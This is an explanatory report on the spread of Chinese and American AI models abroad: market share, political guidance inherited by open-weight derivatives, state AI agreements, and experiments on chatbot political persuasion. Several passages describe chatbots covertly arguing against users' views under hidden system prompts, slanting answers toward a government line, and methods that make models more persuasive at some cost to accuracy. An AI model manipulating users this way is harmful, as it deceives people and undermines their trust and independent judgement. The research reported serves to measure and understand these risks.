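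Counts of website visits don't show how many people use a chatbot, and they leave out phone apps. *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that they also miss organisations that download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The visit data are more than a year old, but ChatGPT and Gemini alone still had about 70 percent of the chatbot app market in early 2026.

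DeepSeek's market share varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated it at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). DeepSeek also did well in Russia and Iran, but few people used it in North America or Europe. Its best markets abroad are places where American services are restricted or access to foreign technology is limited, so part of its success there comes from a lack of competition. Several of these countries' governments are also friendly to Beijing, so a pro-China slant would change less there.

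Africa may matter more, since Microsoft (2026) describes DeepSeek's popularity there as surging, helped by promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In many countries, DeepSeek was most common where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones, so some of its users never chose a Chinese chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's chatbot is completely free.

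Microsoft bases such estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for the devices people use in each country. The adjustment probably matters most where people go online mainly by phone, as many Africans do, so the African estimates may be among the least certain. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 63.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore and 48.6 percent in Norway used a generative AI product. These newer figures combine products from all countries, so they don't show whose chatbots people used.

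### Building on an open-weight model

When a local company runs a downloaded copy of a model, that company has final control over the answers, and the original developer influences them only through what its training left in the parameters.

Most of the evidence on this route comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The figures below come from Colville and colleagues; *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief; and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

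| Measure on Hugging Face | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of new derivative models based on Qwen | First half of 2025 | 39% | Colville and colleagues |
| Share of new derivative models based on any Chinese model | September 2025 | 63% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
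| Total number of Qwen derivatives | March 2026 | Over 100,000 | Luong |

There seems to be no published figure for Qwen's share of new derivatives in 2026. Luong's count is a running total, so it can't be compared with the 39 percent, and the 63 percent covers all Chinese developers. Still, Chinese models had almost certainly become the usual starting point by late 2025.

Download and derivative counts are a much weaker measure of how many people talk to these models. One company might download a model once and serve a million users, while another might download it every time it starts a new server and use it only internally. Many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses. Others sort documents or write code, so politics never comes up. According to Colville and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers built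 over 2,800 models on it in those months. They include a Brazilian legal research tool and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Of these two, only the chatbot seems likely to get many questions about world affairs.

The volume of text a model processes is also a poor measure of how many people it reaches. In one week of March 2026, Chinese models took the top four places and five of the top nine on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models (Lv, 2026, *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*). OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a coding program uses five million tokens in an afternoon, and a question about Taiwan and its answer use a thousand, the program counts as much as 5,000 such conversations, even though no human reads most of its text.

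Some people use OpenRouter to ask about politics, and the Chinese models available there may bring up China when asked about other countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, used OpenRouter to ask four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China. In just under 10 percent of the 5,760 English answers, the models replaced much of the requested information with material about China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

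On the ten worst topics, the average rate was 24 percent in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about political opposition or human rights triggered the official language whether the country was a friend or a rival of China, while questions about food and geography almost never did. The companies have to show regulators that their models handle sensitive subjects safely, and they may have trained the models to react to the subject regardless of the country.

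CEIAS asked each question only once per language and had Claude score the answers. OpenRouter also passes requests to different hosts, which may add their own system prompts, so the results may not apply to downloaded copies of the models. A reader who asks about Australia and gets a speech about China will probably notice, which makes such answers clumsy propaganda, though they are still a nuisance to anyone who builds a product on these models.

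### What foreign developers inherit

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville and colleagues, is the broadest study of what happens to a Chinese model's stance when the model is used outside China. The China Media Project published it in 2026 with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations. The researchers tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign firms that had built on Chinese models. None of the companies' models was completely free of official Chinese guidance.

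The study is qualitative. The researchers asked questions on sensitive subjects, opened a new chat for each one and repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer. They then judged whether the answers contained official slogans or played down criticism. This method can show that guidance occurs in a model, but not how often an ordinary user would see it. A single guided answer is also enough to stop a model from counting as "completely free".

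Their case of Moonshot's Kimi K2 shows that the answers a foreign company receives can depend heavily on how it gets the model. The downloadable version kept closer to the Chinese government's positions than Moonshot's international website, which could search foreign sources but cut some answers off. When the researchers asked the downloadable version in English how to organise a cross-border protest, without mentioning a country, it replied that activities "in China" must comply with national laws.

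A developer may find it easier to rent the model through Moonshot's programming interface (API). Colville and colleagues think the API probably has the same filter as the website, though they did not test it. If so, Moonshot would still control part of the foreign product's output, even if the product carried a local company's name.

The Japanese company Abeja retrained Qwen2.5 with a 100 million yen grant from Japan's economy ministry. Abeja wanted a small model that works well in Japanese and runs offline in offices and factories. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model answered in Chinese. It briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials, and in one answer it wrote that it was developed by Alibaba Cloud and was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The model acknowledged Japanese control of the disputed Senkaku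 Islands when a question used only their Japanese name, but when the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

Abeja probably never tried to change the model's views on China, since they matter little in a factory assistant. Its case shows that a stance can remain after a model is trained for another purpose, as Ito and Takaguchi also found with Japanese models. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer tries to remove the stance.

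Results conflict on how completely developers can remove censorship from Chinese models. Interpretic AI reported removing nearly all of it from a Qwen model. Colville and colleagues examined several attempts to retrain or "de-censor" Chinese models and found that none removed all the guidance. The altered models would discuss forbidden subjects but still gave guided answers. Colville and colleagues also cite cases in which the censorship returned after someone compressed a retrained model to fit on a smaller computer.

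Both findings could be right. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a developer can collect examples and train the model not to refuse. A flattering answer about China's international reputation looks like any other answer, and a developer who knows little about China may not see anything to correct. A convincing study would ask a Chinese model and its foreign derivatives several hundred questions, and have people judge each answer's accuracy and stance without knowing which model wrote it.

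Developers have little reason to retrain a large model. Retraining costs money, and under the EU's AI Act a company that substantially retrains a model takes on more legal duties than one that merely uses it. Choosing carefully among the available versions is cheaper. Colville and colleagues found almost no guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, and some of the heaviest in DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of the better-known DeepSeek-R1.

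A new owner can also add its own political restrictions. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 that gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. These restrictions probably benefit the local government, and China contributed a free model that others could adapt.

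### Agreements between governments

Chinese officials describe their country's AI diplomacy as help for poorer countries. In April 2025 Xi told officials to help the Global South close the "global intelligence divide", and the government promises in its plans that all countries will have an equal right to develop and use AI. Officials contrast this with American export controls and closed models. China also aims to gain influence. Gao Wen, a scientist who briefed the party leadership on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2018 that whoever opens up new areas of AI will have more say in world affairs.

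China offers free models, training, cloud services and help with adapting models to local languages. Since March 2025 its main planning agency has signed memorandums on AI cooperation with at least eight countries, including Cambodia, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Pakistan, Brazil and Hungary. Colville and colleagues read these as signs that the governments have endorsed Chinese AI. That may be too strong, because a promise to deepen cooperation doesn't commit anybody to a particular model. A centre in Guangxi province trains models for Southeast Asian languages and has set up branches in Indonesia, Malaysia and Laos. At the United Nations, China and Zambia lead a group on building AI skills. By the time of the study, only Chinese companies had presented their products there.

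The clearest product of these efforts is NurAI, an Islamic chatbot from Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that also runs online government services. Zetrix built it on DeepSeek-V3 with technical help from DeepSeek's staff, and markets it as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models. Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised it at its launch in August 2025. Zetrix also houses a Malaysian-Chinese AI centre that it set up with a company owned by the Guangxi government. Colville and colleagues report that Guangxi provided 10 billion yuan for the project, but they also say the province's entire AI industry fund is 3.3 billion yuan, so the larger figure may be a mistake.

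NurAI's answers reflect both its makers' religious aims and Beijing's political positions. When asked about gay rights in Malay or Indonesian, it urged gay people to "turn towards Allah". When asked in those languages about China's international reputation, it gave only positive points. It also defended China's conduct in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs are Muslim. In Malay, it presented support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that accepts Beijing's claim to the island. A Malaysian who wanted religious guidance might trust such an answer more than the same claim from a Chinese official.

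The researchers also found that a misplaced apostrophe could change NurAI's answer. When they asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", they got balanced information, but with "it's own country" they got the official Chinese position. They think the typo made the model fall back on DeepSeek's original training. That may be right, but DeepSeek's answers vary from one run to the next, so ruling out chance would take many repetitions of both spellings.

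Zetrix controls NurAI's output, and nobody has shown that a Chinese official asked for any of these answers. Zetrix may simply have kept DeepSeek's stance, or tried to avoid offending a partner.

The United States has a more commercial programme. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The programme's stated aims include more exports, American jobs and stronger alliances. One official hoped that the world's AI would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Applicants had to explain how their package would advance US national interests, and the departments of State and War could take part in the review. The announcement included no rules for what the models should say about politics.

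Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department approved the first 33 groups in mid-November, Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. (The programme's name now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".) American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of packages, with faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without a complete package.

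An approved package does not necessarily have a buyer. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If that happens, the programme will add little to America's reach. The packages are also not necessarily chatbots for the public. Salesforce's, for example, consists of AI agents for businesses and governments, which run on models from Salesforce and other companies.

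The largest recent deal is mainly about hardware. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) said that Qatar could import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. The chips don't determine the political values of the models that run on them, and unless the terms forbid it, a data centre in Qatar could use them to run Qwen.

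So far, both governments can show signed documents more easily than they can show users. Both say they are sharing technology, and both also want influence. American officials have a say in which packages their programme promotes, and most of the models promoted under the Chinese agreements went through the censors' filing process at home. This does not show that officials in either country chose the answers people abroad get.

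### Why countries adopt foreign models

Adopters have good reasons for choosing a foreign model, and these are seldom political. Chinese chatbots had little to offer in 2023, when Baidu launched Ernie Bot with only pre-recorded demonstrations. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* calls the launch a flop. By 2025 Chinese open-weight models were nearly as good as the best closed ones, they were free to download, and many could run on modest hardware. Start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on them. Colville and colleagues cite a survey of 292 European AI users in which 87 percent were willing to use a Chinese model.

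Licences have become looser too. Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, but it lets anyone use, change and redistribute Qwen3. Kimi K2's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to credit the model, but few local products are that large.

Language coverage also affects which models are adopted abroad. Qwen3's developer says it supports 119 languages. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Southeast Asia, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main model. Singapore can afford American technology, so price alone is unlikely to explain the choice. A government that wants a chatbot to explain benefits in Malay or Tamil may reasonably care more about its grammar than about its answers about Tibet, though it should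 care about both if schools will use the chatbot.

Many governments also want independence. No foreign company can switch off a model they have downloaded or raise its price, as OpenAI or Google could with a model they rent. American policy has strengthened this motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in the same week as the approved export packages, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The stated reason is that the chips might be diverted. But a Malaysian official could fairly conclude that depending on American technology is also risky, and Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil have all signed AI agreements with China.

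Open weights provide only part of this independence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei sells access to DeepSeek through its cloud services in South Africa and other African countries. A customer of that service depends on a Chinese company's servers even though the model is free, and would have to run the model on its own computers to fully control the answers.

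## Whether conversation with a chatbot changes political beliefs

A chatbot can be very good at persuading people and still change few minds in a country, because most of its users never argue with it. Most experiments measure the effect of political conversations with a chatbot that is trying to persuade people. These conversations have large effects, at least for a while, but they seem to be rare when people use chatbots for their own purposes.

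### When people agree to talk politics

The largest study of persuasive conversations is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinions moved by 9.4 points in the average condition.

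Part of that effect comes from the conversation itself. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the model moved them about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, which makes it easier to detect a difference of about 3 points.

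They also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Extra post-training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In the method that worked best, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on modest hardware became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need one of the leading models. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added only about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect.

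The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies was to tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved opinions 10.6 points, 27 percent more than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Personalisation, where the model knew the user's views or details such as age and party, added less than half a point on average. This is some reassurance for people who worry that a chatbot will exploit what users have told it, though a chatbot could learn much more from a year of private conversations than from a form with a few personal details.

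More persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all conversations, 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When GPT-4o (March 2025 version) was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30 percent of that model's claims would be inaccurate.

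However, the false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A state could probably influence people mostly with true statements, by choosing which ones to include.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in an election, and asked about their preferences and voting intentions before and after. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their countries' 2025 elections.

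On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effects on whom people said they would vote for were:

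| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in intended votes for that candidate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

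Each figure compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival, so it is larger than the effect of having one conversation rather than none. In the American experiment, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for her, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one that argued for him.

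These effects are still large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the experiments, puts the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

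Telling the Canadian chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence also reduced its effect on intended votes, from 9.8 points to about 2.9. The same instruction did not significantly change the effect of the chatbot supporting Mark Carney.

The evidence on how long the effects last is weaker. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They did this by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. This comparison is not randomised, so it could include people who were changing their minds for other reasons.

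A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up gave a similar estimate, 26 percent of the original effect on candidate preference, but it was not statistically significant. The effect on intention to vote for Harris was still significant, while the effect on intention to vote for Trump had vanished. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A reasonable guess from both studies is that somewhat more than half of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a month.

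### Whether people discount a chatbot they distrust

Participants in the voter experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. The results could understate the effect of covert persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position without telling the user that this is its aim, because people who know may resist more. They could also overstate it, because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't argue as hard.

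Chatbots seem to be less persuasive when people suspect them of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found that it was less effective when people saw it as politically biased.

A foreign label alone may not create that suspicion. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o argued against each of 403 Americans' views on whether some government surveillance is necessary or whether social media makes people stupid. It was as persuasive when presented as a Chinese chatbot as when presented as an American one, even though participants were at first less inclined to believe that the Chinese chatbot was sincere and cared about users.

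The experiment did not include a group that received no persuasion, so some of the average movement of about 10 points out of 100 could have come from people with extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle. That drift would affect both labels equally. Neither topic was about China, which is a more serious limit. Someone willing to debate social media with a Chinese chatbot might become wary when it argues that Taiwan is part of China.

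### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues set out to measure what a chatbot could do in ordinary use. They built their own platform, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial chatbots, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks everybody had a normal chatbot, so that they would get used to it and learn to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

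- For 1,422 people, the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot remained normal throughout.
- The other 632 people also had a normal chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

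All participants got four dollars for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. At the end, they answered three questions about basic income, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. The researchers measured changes in the index using standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ. If opinions follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

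| Measure, compared with people whose chatbot did not argue | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
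| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Feeling that it was biased | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069, so the real effect could be twice the estimate or negligible. On the yes-or-no question, the one-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

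The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in lasting effect, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If about 60 percent of that effect faded within a month, as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.36 would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

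### Why covert persuasion did so little

Participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, but basic income came up in only about two of them, so the chatbot had few opportunities to argue. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economics story and suggested topics about money, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

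Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. Being in the covert group raised the chance of getting the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only people who actually got it, the effect on them was the average effect divided by that figure:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

Velez and colleagues report the effect as 0.068 before rounding, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further than the others' did.

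The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark in an answer about rent gives the user few facts, and facts were what made the chatbots persuasive in the other experiments.

The effect may also have faded within days. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group had moved 0.099 standard deviations. The figure was 0.059 when the researchers widened the window to a week. People with a recent opening may differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that the effect faded.

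The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with direct conversations about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. In an earlier test on the platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot under a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of the shift remained three weeks later. The hidden instruction worked much better when people were already talking about the subject.

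Even this restrained effort made people in the covert group slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others did.

### What the choice of topic limits

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought views on it would be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, it has support in both parties, and it is relevant to common questions about jobs and money. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election.

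The results may not carry over directly to foreign affairs, which give a chatbot fewer natural opportunities to influence users' views. On the researchers' platform, the war in Iran accounted for 0.7 percent of conversations, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems and 4.5 percent for everyday matters of money and work. If a chatbot brought up Tibet in an answer about a mortgage, users would notice the attempt to persuade them.

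On the other hand, people may have even weaker views on a distant territorial dispute than on basic income. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. If the same is true of countries, an argument about a territorial dispute could have more effect per sentence than one about basic income, though users would encounter it less often.

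The experiment also tested only one way of delivering a slant, a restrained instruction in the system prompt. It did not test a model that a developer had post-trained to persuade, or search results that favour one side. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might see persuasive content.

### What the shifts would mean for a country

Standard deviations can be turned into numbers of people. Suppose opinion on some question follows a bell curve and the country splits evenly, so that the middle of the curve is the line between supporters and opponents. If a chatbot moves everybody by *d* standard deviations in the same direction, the opponents closest to the line cross it. Their share of the population is

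$$\Phi(d) - 0.5$$

where Φ(*d*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *d*. For the covert effect, Φ(0.034) is 0.5136, so about 1.4 percent of people cross the line. For the open conversation, Φ(0.36) is 0.6406, and about 14 percent cross it.

The experiment's yes-or-no question gave results of 1 and 21 points. The 21-point result is higher than 14, probably in part because almost all the participants initially opposed the position being argued for. In an evenly split country, half the people would already hold that position and so could not switch to it.

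In a country with 50 million users, the covert effect would take about 680,000 people across the line. At the top of the confidence interval it would be about 1.4 million, and at the bottom almost none. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

1. **Opinion follows a bell curve and splits evenly.** If 70 percent of users were opponents, fewer would be close to the line, and about 590,000 would cross it. If 90 percent were opponents, about 300,000 would.
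2. **The users are like the participants.** The participants were American voters who had volunteered, were somewhat more politically engaged than average and received money for ten conversations a week. Many real users are less active and would meet fewer arguments.
3. **All 50 million use a chatbot with the same slant.** If only a fifth of them did, the number would fall to about 140,000.
4. **People near the line move as far as the average participant.** In the experiment, people whom the chatbot argued into supporting basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations, and those whom it argued out of supporting it moved 0.022. These would mean about 1.1 million and 440,000 people.
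5. **The topic comes up as often as basic income did.** The experimenters had to promote economic topics to get even that much exposure.
6. **The slant stays in place.** The figure describes opinion at the end of eight weeks, and some of the effect would probably fade if the slant stopped.
7. **Nobody responds.** Users don't leave, journalists don't expose the slant, and no rival government pushes the other way.
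8. **Opinions don't spread.** Users neither convince nor get corrected by people who don't use the chatbot.

Most people who switch sides in this calculation move only from slightly against to slightly in favour, and few would march or change their vote because of it. A shift of this size could decide a close referendum, but countries seldom decide foreign policy by referendum.

If all 50 million users had one openly persuasive conversation instead, about 7 million would cross, at least until the effect faded. Every user would have to take part in a debate on a subject the state had chosen. Rand similarly says that chatbots in election campaigns can persuade only the people who engage with them, which Waldron describes as a high bar.

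### Framing and omission

A chatbot can also slant its answers without arguing for anything. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with accurate accounts of two events in American history, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests for courses on the history of minorities. The study randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about both events in Wikipedia summaries or in one of three versions by GPT-4o: its default account, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

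| Version by GPT-4o | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (3.47) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal | 0.14 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal | 0.28 |
| Conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative | 0.13 |

The default result matters most here because nobody had asked the model to take a side. The model moved opinions about four times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion did. But the researchers chose what people read, and few people would read about the Seattle strike in everyday use. The researchers also asked about closely related issues and measured the effect immediately afterwards.

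Wikipedia is also an imperfect baseline, because it may have a framing of its own. The experiment shows that the default summaries left readers with more liberal views than Wikipedia's did. The liberal framing shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. A state's framing of events might similarly work best on people who already sympathise with that state.

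Framing includes which facts an account leaves out, but Shu and colleagues changed the whole text, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of omission. The findings on facts suggest that this effect could be quite large. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Taken at face value, ten extra claims for one side would add about 3 points, but this is only a rough guide because the prompting strategies they compared also differed in other ways. Rand also warns that arguments made from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

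Leaving information out would suit a state that wants to influence users, because they would see nothing to object to. Participants in the field experiment noticed brief arguments about basic income and thought somewhat less of the chatbot. A reader is much less likely to notice that an account of a protest leaves out how many people died.

To isolate the effect of an omission, researchers could give two groups the same account of a crackdown, except that in one version a harmless sentence of equal length replaces a sentence about the deaths. They could then ask both groups what happened and whether the government acted reasonably, on the same day and again a month later.

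### Direct questions about foreign affairs

Somebody who asks a chatbot which country owns an island has already raised the subject, so a slanted chatbot doesn't need to bring it up. Its answer can also be as long as the arguments in an openly persuasive conversation. The field experiment's main result is therefore weak evidence about such answers, and the effect on people who ask could be closer to 0.36 than to 0.034.

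But few people ask about any one dispute. If a slanted answer moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about one user in ten would have to ask for the average effect across all users to match eight weeks of covert persuasion. If one in fifty asked, that would be a million people in the country of 50 million, and about 140,000 of them would change sides. The share who ask might be much higher during a war or a border crisis, when many people want to know what happened and opinion matters most.

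According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, 0.51 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, although the midterm elections were only weeks away. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, somebody who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on such subjects, though a few people probably account for a large share of them. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be those most interested in politics, and their views tend to be hard to change.

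In the persuasion experiments, participants began with an opinion and the chatbot argued against it. But a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar dispute may have no opinion yet, so the answer could create one. That might be easier than changing an existing view, since the person has no counterarguments ready, but an opinion formed from a single answer may also be easy to change.

### Effects over years

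The experiments lasted weeks, but people may use the same chatbot for years. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the framing study, said the modest effects it found "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*.

Whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up depends mainly on how much they fade. Suppose every eight weeks of covert persuasion adds 0.034 standard deviations. If 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives each month, about 16 percent survives eight weeks, and the total never rises above about 0.04. If nothing faded, the total after five years would be 1.1 standard deviations, a very large shift in public opinion. If a third of each gain were permanent and the rest vanished, the total after five years would be about 0.37, roughly the immediate effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

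The field experiment doesn't support the higher figures. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing, and people who encountered more arguments were no more persuaded. But seven weekly surveys can't rule out slow growth of this size, because the uncertainty in each was at least about half as large as the final effect. Repeating one argument about basic income is also different from giving years of answers that all present the same country in a good light. An adult may ignore a repeated argument, but a pupil who learns a country's history from one chatbot may never find out that another version exists.

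### Users with few other sources

The experiments took place in the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland, where people can easily check what a chatbot tells them. Slanted answers might change beliefs more where checking is harder, unless the local state media already give a similar account of the world.

A slanted chatbot could have more effect on users whose language has little reliable news online, and on those who use a foreign model inside a local product and have no reason to suspect a slant. A study of these groups would need to compare users of a slanted chatbot with otherwise similar users of a balanced one, and record what other news each person sees.

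### Other sources and rival chatbots

Sceptics can reply that people also hear from newspapers, relatives, colleagues and other chatbots. Vargiu and Nai note that political messages compete with one another in real life and that people can ignore a source altogether. This is a strong reason to doubt effects measured minutes after a conversation, but a weaker reason to reduce the field experiment's 0.034 any further, because its participants kept their usual news and friends for all eight weeks. In the voter experiment, about a third of one effect likewise remained a month later, after weeks of ordinary campaigning.

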